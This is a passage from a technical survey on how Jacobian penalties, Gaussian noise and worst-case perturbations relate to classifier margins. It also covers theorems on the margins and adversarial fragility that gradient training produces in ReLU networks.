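With λ = ε, this is an upper bound on the linearised worst-case loss and equals it when m is at most 1. With λ = σ/√(2π), it is an upper bound on the linearised Gaussian loss and equals it only at m = 1. The table compares them for a gradient norm of 2 and σ = ε = 0.1.

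| Output margin | Plain hinge | Average over Gaussian noise | Hinge plus σ‖∇m‖/√(2π) | Worst case | Hinge plus ε‖∇m‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.2 |

At m = 0.5, random noise hardly changes the average loss. The hinge is a straight line there, so a draw that lowers the margin raises the loss by as much as the opposite draw reduces it. At m = 2, the loss is zero with or without the noise. The average changes only when noise pushes the margin across the kink at m = 1, so the extra loss is concentrated within a few multiples of s of that point and falls off symmetrically.

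The same pattern appears in how strongly each loss penalizes a larger gradient. Under Gaussian noise, a small increase in ‖∇m‖ raises the loss at a rate of σφ((1 − m)/s). In the example, this rate is 0.040 at m = 1, 0.024 at m = 1.2 and 0.002 at m = 0.5. The uniform penalty applies a rate of 0.040 everywhere. It therefore also flattens the network around points that are badly misclassified or already safe, where doing so barely reduces the loss under random noise. The worst-case loss applies the full rate ε to misclassified points, because an adversary always moves the input in the harmful direction. A uniform penalty is thus closer to the worst-case loss than to the loss under random noise. Its remaining error is that it still penalizes the gradient at points whose margin exceeds 1 + ε‖∇m‖.

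At m = 1.2, the average hinge loss under random noise is higher than the worst-case loss, because ε limits the length of a worst-case perturbation but Gaussian noise has no limit. A perturbation of length 0.1 in the harmful direction lowers the margin to exactly 1, and about one random draw in six goes further in that direction.

For a linear score, the shared-budget theorem showed that the hinge loss plus a penalty outside the hinge is exactly a worst-case loss. A network's gradient differs from point to point, so an adversary with one budget for the whole training set would use it where the gradient norm is largest. In the linearised problem with every margin at most 1, the matching penalty is therefore on the largest gradient norm in the training set, whereas the usual Jacobian penalty is on the average.

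### How the penalty trades margin against fit

The effect on fit is easiest to see with the decision boundary held still. Take a fixed network and one correctly classified input, and multiply the network's output by a factor a ≥ 0. The output margin becomes am, the gradient norm becomes a‖∇m‖, and the penalised loss is

max(0, 1 − am) + λa‖∇m‖.

While the scale a is below 1/m, increasing it lowers the hinge loss by m per unit and raises the penalty by λ‖∇m‖ per unit. Above 1/m, the hinge loss is zero and only the penalty grows. If m is greater than λ‖∇m‖, the best scale is therefore a = 1/m, which brings the hinge loss to zero and leaves a penalty of λ‖∇m‖/m. If m is smaller than λ‖∇m‖, the best scale is zero and the hinge loss stays at 1.

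The condition m > λ‖∇m‖ is equivalent to m/‖∇m‖ > λ, so the penalised loss fits the point exactly when its linearised margin exceeds λ. The coefficient λ therefore acts as a distance in input space. For example, if m = 0.5 and the gradient norm is 2, the linearised margin is 0.25. At λ = 0.1, the best scale is 2 and the total loss is 0.4. At λ = 0.3, the same scale gives a total loss of 1.2, which is more than the loss of 1 from an output of zero.

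After the best rescaling, the loss of a fitted point is λ divided by its linearised margin. With the penalty, training can then reduce this loss only by changing the shape of the function to increase the margin. The plain hinge loss does not encourage larger margins, because rescaling alone can bring it to zero.

With several training points, the same scale applies to all of them, and the penalty can leave some underfitted. Suppose two points have output margins 1 and 0.2, and both have gradient norm 1. At λ = 0.3 the best scale is 1. The first point then has no hinge loss, and the second, though correctly classified, has a hinge loss of 0.8. Removing that loss would require a scale of 5, which lowers the total objective only if λ is below 0.1. This threshold is half the second point's linearised margin of 0.2, because scaling up the output also raises the penalty at the first point.

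The two noise-robust losses respond to rescaling differently:

- The worst-case loss is max(0, 1 − a(m − ε‖∇m‖)). It has the same threshold as the penalty, with ε in place of λ, but above the threshold a large enough scale brings it to zero, as with linear classifiers.
- The Gaussian loss has no threshold. For any correctly classified point the best scale is positive, however small the linearised margin. It is also finite, because at a very large scale the occasional draws that cross the boundary become very expensive.

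For the point with linearised margin 0.25 and σ = 0.1, the Gaussian loss is lowest at a scale of about 14, where it is 0.016. The uniform penalty with λ = σ/√(2π) stops at a scale of 2, where the Gaussian loss is still 0.16. The uniform penalty therefore keeps this point's scores much smaller than training under random noise would. The point is classified the same way at either scale, but in a real network the scale affects how much weight training gives it relative to other points.

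### Smooth losses and the kink

Much of the theory of training with noise concerns smooth losses, for which the penalty takes a different form. For a smooth loss ℓ(m), a second-order expansion gives

average of ℓ(m(x + n)) ≈ ℓ(m) + ½σ²ℓ″(m)‖∇m‖² + ½σ²ℓ′(m)Δm,

where Δm is the sum of the second derivatives of m over all input coordinates. There is no first-order term, because the noise has mean zero. The first of the two added terms is a Jacobian penalty weighted by the curvature of the loss, and the second depends on the curvature of the network. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) writes them together as a multiple of the trace of the loss's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the input.

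The curvature term is awkward to train with. It requires second derivatives of the network, and it can be negative without limit, so minimising it directly could drive the objective towards minus infinity. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, shows why one can leave it out when the loss is the squared error. For that loss, ℓ′ is the difference between the network's output and the target. Without noise, the best possible output at each input is the average of the targets that occur there, and small noise shifts this optimum only by an amount of order σ². At the optimum, the average difference between output and target is therefore also of order σ². Multiplied by the σ² already in front of it, the curvature term becomes negligible, and what remains is

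½σ² × the average squared norm of the Jacobian.

This argument allows individual errors to be large, provided that they cancel on average at each input. It requires plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the optimum. It shows that the two objectives have the same minimiser for small noise, not that they are equal for every setting of the weights, so it does not describe the early part of training.

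Bishop obtains a similar result for cross-entropy, but with a weight on the Jacobian penalty. When the penalty is written in terms of the output margin, this weight is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The weight is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.20 at 1 and 0.007 at 5. Cross-entropy under noise therefore also penalizes the Jacobian mainly at uncertain points, though the weight falls gradually as the margin grows.

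The hinge loss has ℓ″ = 0 everywhere except at m = 1, where the second derivative does not exist, so the expansion gives no Jacobian penalty if the kink is ignored. Ginodi's formula supplies the missing part, which near the kink does not scale with σ² as a second-order term would. At m = 1 and gradient norm 2, halving σ from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the extra hinge loss, from 0.080 to 0.040, while the extra cross-entropy falls to a quarter, from about 0.0039 to 0.0010. At m = 0.5, the same change reduces the extra hinge loss from 0.0004 to a few billionths.

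A second-order penalty reappears in the average over many training points. The extra hinge loss, integrated over all m, is s²/2. If the output margins have density ρ near 1, and the gradient norm is about the same at all points with margins near 1, the average extra loss is ½ρσ²‖∇m‖². This has the same form as for a smooth loss, with ρ in place of ℓ″. But only points near the kink contribute, so the penalty weakens as training moves points past it.

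For points well below the kink, ℓ′ is −1 and the Gaussian hinge loss has almost no gradient term. The leading effect of the noise is −½σ²Δm, which comes entirely from the curvature of the network, so a Jacobian penalty does not capture it. Bishop's cancellation does not remove this term for a point that remains underfitted and has no opposing label at the same input.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extend the analysis to noise on hidden layers as well as the input. For noise on the input alone, their penalty is

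½σ² Tr(JᵀHJ),

where J is the Jacobian and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. A remainder contains everything else, including the curvature of the network. For the squared error H is the identity, and the penalty reduces to ½σ² times the squared Frobenius norm of J, which is the sum of its squared entries. Their theorem assumes that the loss is infinitely differentiable, so it does not cover the hinge.

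Camuto and colleagues also compared the size of the remainder with that of the penalty. They added noise with variances from 0.1 to 4 at every layer of untrained six-layer networks with 256 units per layer. Across 250 random initialisations, the penalty was larger than the remainder on every batch, for both an image and a regression data set. It also stayed larger during the first 100 steps of training. This is evidence that the penalty captures most of the effect at the start of training. But ignoring the remainder could still cause a substantial error, and the measurements do not cover fully trained networks, whose curvature may be quite different.

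### Many classes

With more than two classes, each rival class j has its own output margin, f_y − fⱼ, and its own gradient, ∇f_y − ∇fⱼ. The largest of the rivals' terms determines the worst-case hinge loss, as it does for linear scores, but with ∇f_y − ∇fⱼ in place of w_y − wⱼ. The Gaussian version has no known closed form, because it requires the expected maximum of several correlated normal variables. Ginodi therefore uses a looser loss that sums the rivals' hinge losses instead of taking the largest. Each term in the sum has the two-class closed form, with s = σ‖w_y − wⱼ‖ for linear scores and s = σ‖∇f_y − ∇fⱼ‖ for a network.

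A Jacobian penalty usually takes the Frobenius norm of the whole Jacobian, which random projections can estimate with little computation. This norm bounds the gradient differences that determine the linearised margin, since ‖∇f_y − ∇fⱼ‖ is never more than √2 times the Frobenius norm. But a network with a larger Frobenius norm can still have a larger linearised margin. Suppose a network with two scores has gradients (10, 0) and (10, 1) at some input, and another has (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The Frobenius norms are 14.2 and 1.4, but the differences between the gradients have norms 1 and 2. At the same lead of 0.5, the first network therefore has a linearised margin of 0.5 and the second only 0.25.

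The first network looks worse because both of its scores rise together as the input moves, which doesn't change its decisions. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) avoid this problem in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* by penalizing only the gradients of the differences between class scores. Their Cross-Lipschitz penalty is the average of ‖∇f_l − ∇f_k‖² over all pairs of classes and all training points. Adding the same function to every score changes neither this penalty nor the cross-entropy loss.

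For K classes, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty at a single input equals (2/K)‖J‖²_F − 2‖ḡ‖², where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm and ḡ is the average of the K gradients. A network whose last layer has separate weights for each class can subtract the average score from every score without changing any decision, which makes ḡ zero. In the first network above, this reduces the Frobenius norm from 14.2 to 0.7. Training fully under a Frobenius penalty should therefore make ḡ zero, and the two penalties then differ only by a constant factor. A nonzero ḡ is mainly a problem when comparing networks trained without the penalty, or when training stops early.

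A more lasting problem is that both penalties treat all rival classes alike, although the input margin depends only on the nearest boundary. Suppose one rival trails by 20 with a gradient difference of norm 10, and another trails by 1 with a difference of norm 2. Their linearised distances are 2 and 0.5, so the second rival sets the margin. But a squared penalty is 25 times larger for the first difference than for the second. With hundreds of classes, most of the penalty may come from rivals that no small perturbation could make the classifier predict.

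Penalties derived from cross-entropy do weight rival classes differently. In the noise penalty ½σ²Tr(JᵀHJ), the trace equals half the sum of pᵢpⱼ‖∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ‖² over all ordered pairs of classes, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i. Pairs in which either class is improbable therefore contribute little. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out a similar weighting in the squared gradient of the cross-entropy loss, where every difference involves the correct class. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) combines a cross-entropy loss under noise with a second loss that penalizes inconsistent outputs. The cross-entropy loss contributes a penalty weighted by its curvature, while the consistency loss penalizes the whole Jacobian uniformly.

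Weighting by probability also has a disadvantage. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, note that the gradient of the loss is small whenever the loss is small, even if the gradients of the scores are large. A network can therefore reduce a penalty on the loss gradient by becoming very confident, without making its scores any flatter. A penalty on the Jacobian itself prevents this, because scaling up the scores increases the penalty.

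### The penalised loss as a stand-in for the worst case

To first order, training with a smooth loss on worst-case perturbations is equivalent to adding a gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues consider training on an equal mixture of clean inputs and inputs with a worst-case perturbation of size ε. For small ε, this amounts to adding ε/2 times the dual norm of the loss gradient to the ordinary loss. Random noise gives a penalty that scales with σ², because its first-order effects cancel between draws. A worst-case perturbation instead aligns with the gradient, so its effects add up across coordinates.

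Wu and Li replace the gradient of the loss with the Jacobian and add a theory of how the penalised loss behaves on new data. Their bound for Euclidean perturbations takes four steps:

1. Expand the loss to first order around the input.
2. Bound the increase by ε times the norm of the loss gradient, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. Split that gradient by the chain rule. If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the scores, the increase is at most εL‖J‖_F.
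4. Replace L‖J‖_F with ½ + ½L²‖J‖²_F, which is never smaller.

The result is the original loss plus ½ε + ½εL²‖J‖²_F. If the limit is instead on the largest change in any coordinate, the penalty is εL times the sum of the absolute values of J's entries. For cross-entropy, L is at most √2 in the first case and at most 1 in the second.

The squared form is convenient but can be very loose. In the two-class case with L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the fourth step leaves the bound at 0.1 for a gradient of norm 1 but raises it from 1 to 5.05 for a gradient of norm 10. For the hinge loss, the first step is also invalid at the kink, but linearising the margin instead gives the same bound, since the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls.

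Wu and Li modify their bound before using it as a training loss. They drop the constant ½ε, which does not affect the minimiser, and multiply the penalty by an adjustable factor because the bound may be too strict. With these changes, the penalised loss may fall below even the first-order worst-case loss. They call it an approximate upper bound, and in a small test on handwritten digits it stayed above the loss under attack throughout training. The attack may miss the most damaging perturbation, so the test could reveal a failure of the bound but could not confirm that it holds.

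The second part of the theory bounds the difference between the penalised loss on the training set and on new data. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. The explicit bounds assume cross-entropy, bounded inputs and weights, ReLU activations, and no hidden unit with an input of exactly zero, because the Jacobian would be undefined there. They also assume that the average Jacobian norm over the training points stays below a value r during training. The complexity of the ordinary loss then falls as r falls, so a smaller Jacobian tightens the bound for both clean and perturbed inputs.

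The value of r depends on the training data, but the standard theory requires the class of functions to be fixed in advance. Wu and Li reply that one can treat r as fixed in the proof, or take the largest r over possible training sets. The second option is sound but could make r much larger than the value seen in any one experiment.

The bound is also too loose to be informative. It grows with the square root of the number of weights divided by the number of training points, and the digit experiment uses a network with roughly 100,000 weights and 1,000 training images. With the measured Jacobian norm of 76.7 for perturbations limited per coordinate, the complexity term alone exceeds 10,000, while a classifier that guesses uniformly among ten digits has a cross-entropy of 2.3. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect smaller Jacobians to help on new data, but no estimate of how much.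 The bound also applies to the penalised loss, so any conclusion about the true worst-case loss depends on the first-order approximation.

### Where the approximation fails

The linearised losses are accurate if the gradient changes little over the length of the perturbation. Reading m/‖∇m‖ as an input margin requires the stronger condition that the gradient changes little all the way to the decision boundary. A Jacobian penalty can therefore describe the effect of very small noise correctly even when m/‖∇m‖ is a poor estimate of the margin.

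Strong curvature can make the error arbitrarily large. For example, the one-dimensional output margin m(x) = 2 − 100x² has zero hinge loss and zero gradient at x = 0. The penalised loss is therefore zero and the linearised margin is infinite, but the actual boundary is 0.14 away. Training with a penalty only at the training points could favour such a function, which is flat at each training point and falls steeply on either side.

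In high dimensions, curvature too small to matter for a worst-case perturbation of length σ can still have a large effect under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Suppose the output margin has a second derivative of −0.05 in each of 3,072 input coordinates. This curvature lowers the margin by only 0.00025 for a perturbation of length 0.1, but by 0.77 on average for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, because the contributions of all the coordinates add up. With a gradient norm of 2, the linearised formula gives a typical change of about 0.2 in either direction, so it would miss the main effect. Whether trained networks have this much curvature has to be measured.

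One remedy is to penalise curvature as well. According to *Adding noise to the input of a model*, adding noise during training is equivalent to penalising the squared size of the network's second derivatives if the objective is suitably regularised, but not if it is unregularised.

A ReLU network bends only at the kinks between its linear regions, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the curvature term in the expansion vanishes. *Shortcut Invariance* uses a smooth activation function to keep this term. In a ReLU network, noise of any realistic size can cross the kinks, and the expansion misses the effect. For example, m(x) = 0.5 − 2max(0, x) has zero gradient at x = −0.01, so both linearised losses stay at 0.5. But the kink is only 0.01 away. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average loss to 0.57, and a worst-case perturbation of length 0.1 raises the loss to 0.68.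 The linearised margin is again infinite, although the boundary is at a distance of 0.26.

A valid bound on the worst case must use the largest gradient norm within distance ε of the input, not just the norm at the input. In the last example this largest norm is 2, and the bound is 0.7, just above the true value of 0.68. Hein and Andriushchenko use the same idea in the local lower bound on the input margin described earlier, which they prove for any number of classes. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, they derive a computable limit on the largest gradient difference in the ball. Replacing this local limit with a single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space reduced the guaranteed distance to between 13% and 69% of its value, depending on the data set and the training method. The computation needed for the local limit grows rapidly with depth, and their training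 penalty uses only the gradients at the training points.

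## Theorems on the margins that gradient training reaches

Training can enlarge margins even when the loss contains no margin term. Once a classifier fits all its training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps changing the weights, moving them towards a maximum-margin solution. For a linear classifier, that solution has the largest possible input margin. For a network, training favours a large output margin relative to the size of the weights, but the resulting input margin can be far smaller than that of other networks that fit the same data.

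### Where the weights of a linear classifier end up

Soudry and colleagues proved that, on separable data, the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches that of the hard-margin support vector machine, which allows no points inside its margin. The boundary therefore ends up as far as possible from the nearest training point.

The form of the gradient explains this. With the exponential loss e^(−m), which nearly equals cross-entropy at large margins, each step adds to w a multiple of

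Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ) yᵢxᵢ.

For a score w·x, a point at distance dᵢ from the boundary has output margin mᵢ = ‖w‖dᵢ. Suppose two points are at distances 1 and 1.5. At ‖w‖ = 2, the farther point has 37% of the nearer point's weight in the sum, and at ‖w‖ = 20 it has 0.005%. Eventually only the nearest points affect the direction of w. The weights of a support vector machine are also a combination of only the nearest points.

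The drift is slow, because ‖w‖ grows only like ln t over t steps. An unpenalised hinge loss produces no such drift.

### Output margin relative to the size of the weights

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to networks in 2019, and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky strengthened it in 2020. Their theorem concerns homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters θ by a positive number α multiplies the score by α^L for some fixed L. A two-layer ReLU network,

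f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

is homogeneous with L = 2, because α enters once through the first layer and once through the second.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate the theorem for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose that the loss is exponential or cross-entropy and that at some time its sum over the training points falls below the value at which an error is still possible. From then on the loss goes to zero, ‖θ‖ goes to infinity, and the direction of θ converges to one that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the problem

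minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point.

This problem is equivalent to maximising the normalised margin, the smallest value of mᵢ/‖θ‖^L. Rescaling θ until the smallest output margin is 1 leaves the normalised margin unchanged and makes it equal to 1/‖θ‖^L, so the smallest norm gives the largest normalised margin. The first-order conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions) are weaker than optimality, so a direction that satisfies them may not be even a local optimum.

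For a linear score without a bias, the smallest normalised margin equals the smallest input margin. For a two-layer network, the normalised margin only gives a lower bound on the input margin. The gradient of the score with respect to the input has norm at most Σ|vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, which is at most ½‖θ‖², so by the Lipschitz bound the input margin is at least twice the normalised margin. This bound can be very loose, and the network with the largest normalised margin may not have the largest input margin.

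### A larger normalised margin with a smaller input margin

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with one training point on each coordinate axis. In 10,000 dimensions, let xᵢ be the point at distance 100 along axis i, and give half of the points each label. Any two points are then 141 apart. Three different networks fit these data with an output margin of exactly 1 at every point:

- The first has one neuron per point, with a negative bias: Σⱼ yⱼ max(0, xⱼ·x/5,000 − 1).
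- The second also has one neuron per point, but no biases: Σⱼ yⱼ max(0, xⱼ·x/10,000).
- The third, added here for comparison, has one neuron per class. Its two weight vectors are the sums of the positive and of the negative points, each divided by 10,000.

The table gives the smallest ‖θ‖² that rescaling the two layers can produce without changing the function.

| Network | ‖θ‖² | Normalised margin | Input margin | Error rate under Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 |
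|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with bias | 20,004 | 0.00005 | 50 | effectively 0 |
| One neuron per point, no bias | 200 | 0.005 | 1.41 | 0.03% |
| One neuron per class | 2.83 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 2.2% |

The network with the largest normalised margin has the smallest input margin. In the first network, each neuron's bias keeps it inactive except near its own point, so a perturbation shorter than 50 affects only one neuron. The biases account for nearly all of that network's weight norm.

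In the second network, each training point lies at the kink of the other 9,999 neurons. Moving a positive point by 0.02 along each of the 5,000 negative axes activates 5,000 neurons. Each lowers the score by 0.0002, and together they cancel the output margin of 1. The whole perturbation has length 1.41.

Random noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 50, but it rarely causes an error in any of the three networks because most of its effects cancel.

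### Why every maximum-margin solution is fragile on such data

The general theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers N training points of length √D in D dimensions. It requires that the points be nearly orthogonal, with no two having an inner product larger than p in absolute value, and that N be at most (D + 1)/(3(p + 1)). Each class must contain at least a fraction c of the points. (The example above has about three times too many points for the theorem, which explains neither more nor less of the arithmetic there.)

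Under these assumptions, every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the first-order conditions has a single short vector that flips every training point. This vector is

z = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, for some η > 0,

and its length is at most of order √(D/(c²N)). Subtracting z from any positive point brings the score from 1 to −1 or lower, and adding it to any negative point does the reverse.

The proof starts from what the conditions imply about the weights. For every neuron j,

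wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ xᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ.

Here λᵢ is never negative, and it is zero unless xᵢ has an output margin of exactly 1. The factor sᵢⱼ is 1 if the neuron is active at xᵢ, 0 if it is inactive, and something in between at the kink. Each neuron's weights are therefore a combination of training points, with signs fixed by their labels. The argument for a positive point then has three steps:

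1. Every training point has an output margin of exactly 1. A point with a larger margin would have λᵢ = 0, so its score would have to come from its small inner products with the other points. That would require coefficients so large that another point's margin would also exceed 1, which contradicts its having a nonzero coefficient.
2. Subtracting z lowers the input to every neuron with a positive vⱼ. The product of wⱼ with Σyᵢxᵢ contains a term of size D for each training point in wⱼ, and the cross terms are too small to cancel it.
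3. Subtracting z also raises the input to every neuron with a negative vⱼ. Some of these neurons may be inactive at first, but the conditions limit how far below zero their inputs can be. The first part of the perturbation brings them all to the threshold, and the rest lowers the score by at least 2.

If the inner products stay bounded and N grows in proportion to D, the length of z stays bounded, although the distance between training points grows like √D. For random points on the sphere, the theorem allows N to be about √D/log D, and z then has length about D^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. A robust network exists in both cases. If the inner products are at most aD for some a below 1, a network with one biased neuron per point fits the data, and no perturbation shorter than (1 − a)√D/4 changes the network's classification of any training point.

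The result holds for any network width and any initial weights. The direction of z depends only on the training data, which matches the familiar observations that one perturbation can change a network's predictions on many inputs and that a perturbation found for one network often works on another.

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks of width 1,000 on random points with random labels until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. They used inputs of dimension D between 100 and 1,000 and up to D^1.5 points, which is far more points than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the points were on the margin, with a 10% tolerance, and the shortest perturbation along z that flipped all of these was still much shorter than √D. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 hardly changed the perturbation's length. The theorem's limit on the number of points may therefore come from the proof technique, although random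 labels contain no pattern that a network could generalise to new points.

### Clusters: good accuracy on new data, poor worst-case robustness

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extend the result from training points to new data, and to training sets larger than the dimension. They assume that the data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √D and are nearly orthogonal, and the points scatter around them with Gaussian noise of standard deviation at most about 1 per coordinate.

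With a training set of at least k ln²D points, which is enough to include every cluster, any two-layer network that satisfies the first-order conditions classifies almost all new points correctly. This holds even if the network has many more parameters than training points, so the drift towards a large normalised margin prevents harmful overfitting here. But when each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length about √(D/k) changes the predicted class of almost every new point. A network with one biased neuron per cluster is just as accurate in the limit and withstands perturbations of length up to √D/8.

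A linear classifier whose weights are the signed sum of the cluster centres, divided by D, shows where the weakness comes from. Its output margin is about 1 on a typical point, but its gradient contains all k centres and has a norm of about √(k/D), so a perturbation of length about √(D/k) can change the decision. Only a point's own centre is needed to classify it correctly, yet the score also changes when the point moves along the other k − 1. Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU networks have the same sensitivity, although they are not linear. With only a few clusters, √(D/k) is comparable to the distance between clusters, and the theorem does not show any loss of robustness.

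The accuracy result also applies to random noise, since each new point is a cluster centre plus a Gaussian perturbation. With D = 10,000, a standard deviation of 1 and about 100 clusters, this random perturbation has a typical length of 100. The worst-case perturbation has a length of order 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The trained network can therefore tolerate the random perturbation but fail under the much shorter worst-case one.

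### Changing the activation function

The drift depends on the architecture as well as the data. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, consider nearly the same clusters, scaled so that the centres have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal. They replace the ReLU with a polynomial version, pReLU, in which the output of a neuron with weights w is

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

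At p = 1, the activation is the ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length 1, a higher p multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1, so the neuron responds mainly to inputs close to the direction of w.

Their robustness theorem compares two hand-built classifiers. The first has one neuron per class, pointing in the average direction of that class, like the last network in the table. It fails under perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters. The second has one pReLU neuron per cluster, with p at least 2, and withstands perturbations of length up to about 0.71. This is half the distance between two cluster centres, so no classifier could guarantee more for two centres from different classes. Both classifiers are accurate on clean data if the scatter is small enough.

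Min and Vidal conjecture that training from very small initial weights reaches the class-average classifier when p = 1 and the per-cluster classifier when p is 3 or somewhat higher. The reason is that early in training, while the neurons are still small and mostly change direction, each neuron turns towards a weighted sum of the points that activate it. Each point's weight is proportional to the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of its angle to the neuron.

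Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with two cluster centres of the same class. At p = 1 the centres have equal weight, so the neuron turns towards their average. At p = 2 the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, and the weighted sum points in the neuron's own direction, so the neuron does not turn. At p = 3 the weights are 0.64 and 0.36, and the neuron turns towards the nearer centre.

Min and Vidal proved part of this for training data containing only the cluster centres. At p = 1, a neuron that comes close to its class average stays close for the rest of the early phase, while at p of 3 or more, a neuron that starts away from the average stays away. *Feature Averaging: An Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Leading to Non-Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) proved the ReLU half by showing that training reaches the class-average network when the second layer is fixed.

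In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the neurons of the ReLU network aligned with the two class averages, while those of the pReLU network with p = 3 aligned with all ten cluster centres. Min and Vidal also trained networks to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, with each digit corresponding to a cluster. Accuracy under worst-case perturbations rose with p, and accuracy on clean digits was slightly higher than with the ReLU. However, the neurons did not align with individual digits, so the theorem does not explain this improvement.

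### How long the drift takes

Even when the limit of training is robust, reaching it can take extremely long. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with one input and two neurons,

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂),

trained on a negative point at −1 and a positive point at +1. The best boundary is at 0, with an input margin of 1. Gradient descent converges to it, but for almost every starting point with low enough loss, the gap to the best margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

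Once each neuron is active at only one of the two training points, the boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

Each neuron's weight and bias then change by equal amounts, and the two neurons' updates gradually become equal in size. The numerator therefore settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights. The denominator grows like ln t, and only this growth moves the boundary towards 0. Under a standard random initialisation, about 10% of successful runs reach a numerator of 1 or more. With a numerator of 1, the denominator must reach 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the best position, which takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

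The result is less damaging for an approximate optimum. With the same numerator, a denominator of 10 already gives 90% of the best margin. A second theorem of Smorodinsky and colleagues applies at finite times, for certain initial weights, and guarantees a shortfall of at least

1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt))

after 7/η steps, where η is the step size. At the earliest such time this is only 2.4% of the best margin. These runs start with zero biases and hence with the boundary already at 0, and training first moves it away.

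According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow on clustered data leads pReLU networks to robust solutions. The proof does not bound the number of steps ordinary gradient descent would need.

Adversarial training changes the direction of the drift, but not its slowness. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy against perturbations of at most ε in each coordinate. If some linear classifier withstands all these perturbations of the training data, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction w of length 1 that maximises the smallest value of

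yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of absolute weights. The error in direction shrinks at least as fast as ln ln t/ln t, and on some data no faster. An earlier proof required steps exponentially small in the dimension.

One of their examples has two positive points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and ε = 0.25. Standard training of a score without a bias converges to weights proportional to (2, 1), while adversarial training converges to (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate. The smallest margin in the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each coordinate, rises from 0.42 to 0.5, but the smallest Euclidean margin falls from 0.56 to 0.5. Adversarial training would therefore raise the error rate at (0.5, 0.25) under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 from 1.3% to 2.3%.

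### Jacobians aligned with the training points

Another kind of theorem concerns which Jacobian would be best at each training point. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, call a classifier normal-aligned if every row of its Jacobian at each training point x is a multiple of x. The score then changes only when the input moves along x. The biased network in the table has this property.

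Near x, a ReLU network is the linear function Jx + b, where J is the Jacobian and b an offset. If y is the correct class and j a rival, the linearised margin between them is

((J_y − J_j)·x + b_y − b_j) / ‖J_y − J_j‖.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first part is at most ‖x‖, with equality when J_y − J_j points along x. Walker and colleagues bound the absolute value of the offset part by λ and prove that, under this bound, the normal-aligned classifier that minimises the training loss also has the largest local robustness. Their result about the loss assumes a bound on ‖J‖² + ‖b‖² at each training point, with the Frobenius norm for J, and data "sparse" enough that the loss at one point can change without affecting the loss at the others.

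The limit on the offset is needed to rule out a constant function that scores the right class highest, which would be perfectly robust because no perturbation changes its output. Walker and colleagues argue that weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, keeps offsets small in practice, so a network needs nonzero Jacobians to separate the classes. They tested this by forcing the Jacobians towards zero, which severely degraded the classifier's performance. This agrees with the calculation for the hinge loss, where a strong enough Jacobian penalty made zero the best output.

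"Local robustness" here means the linearised margin, not the input margin. If the offsets are zero, the largest possible linearised margin is the length of the input, wherever the other training points are. In the example with 10,000 points, this would be 100 for every point. But two points of opposite classes are only 141 apart, so their input margins cannot both exceed 71. The boundary must bend somewhere between them, and the theorem does not show where.

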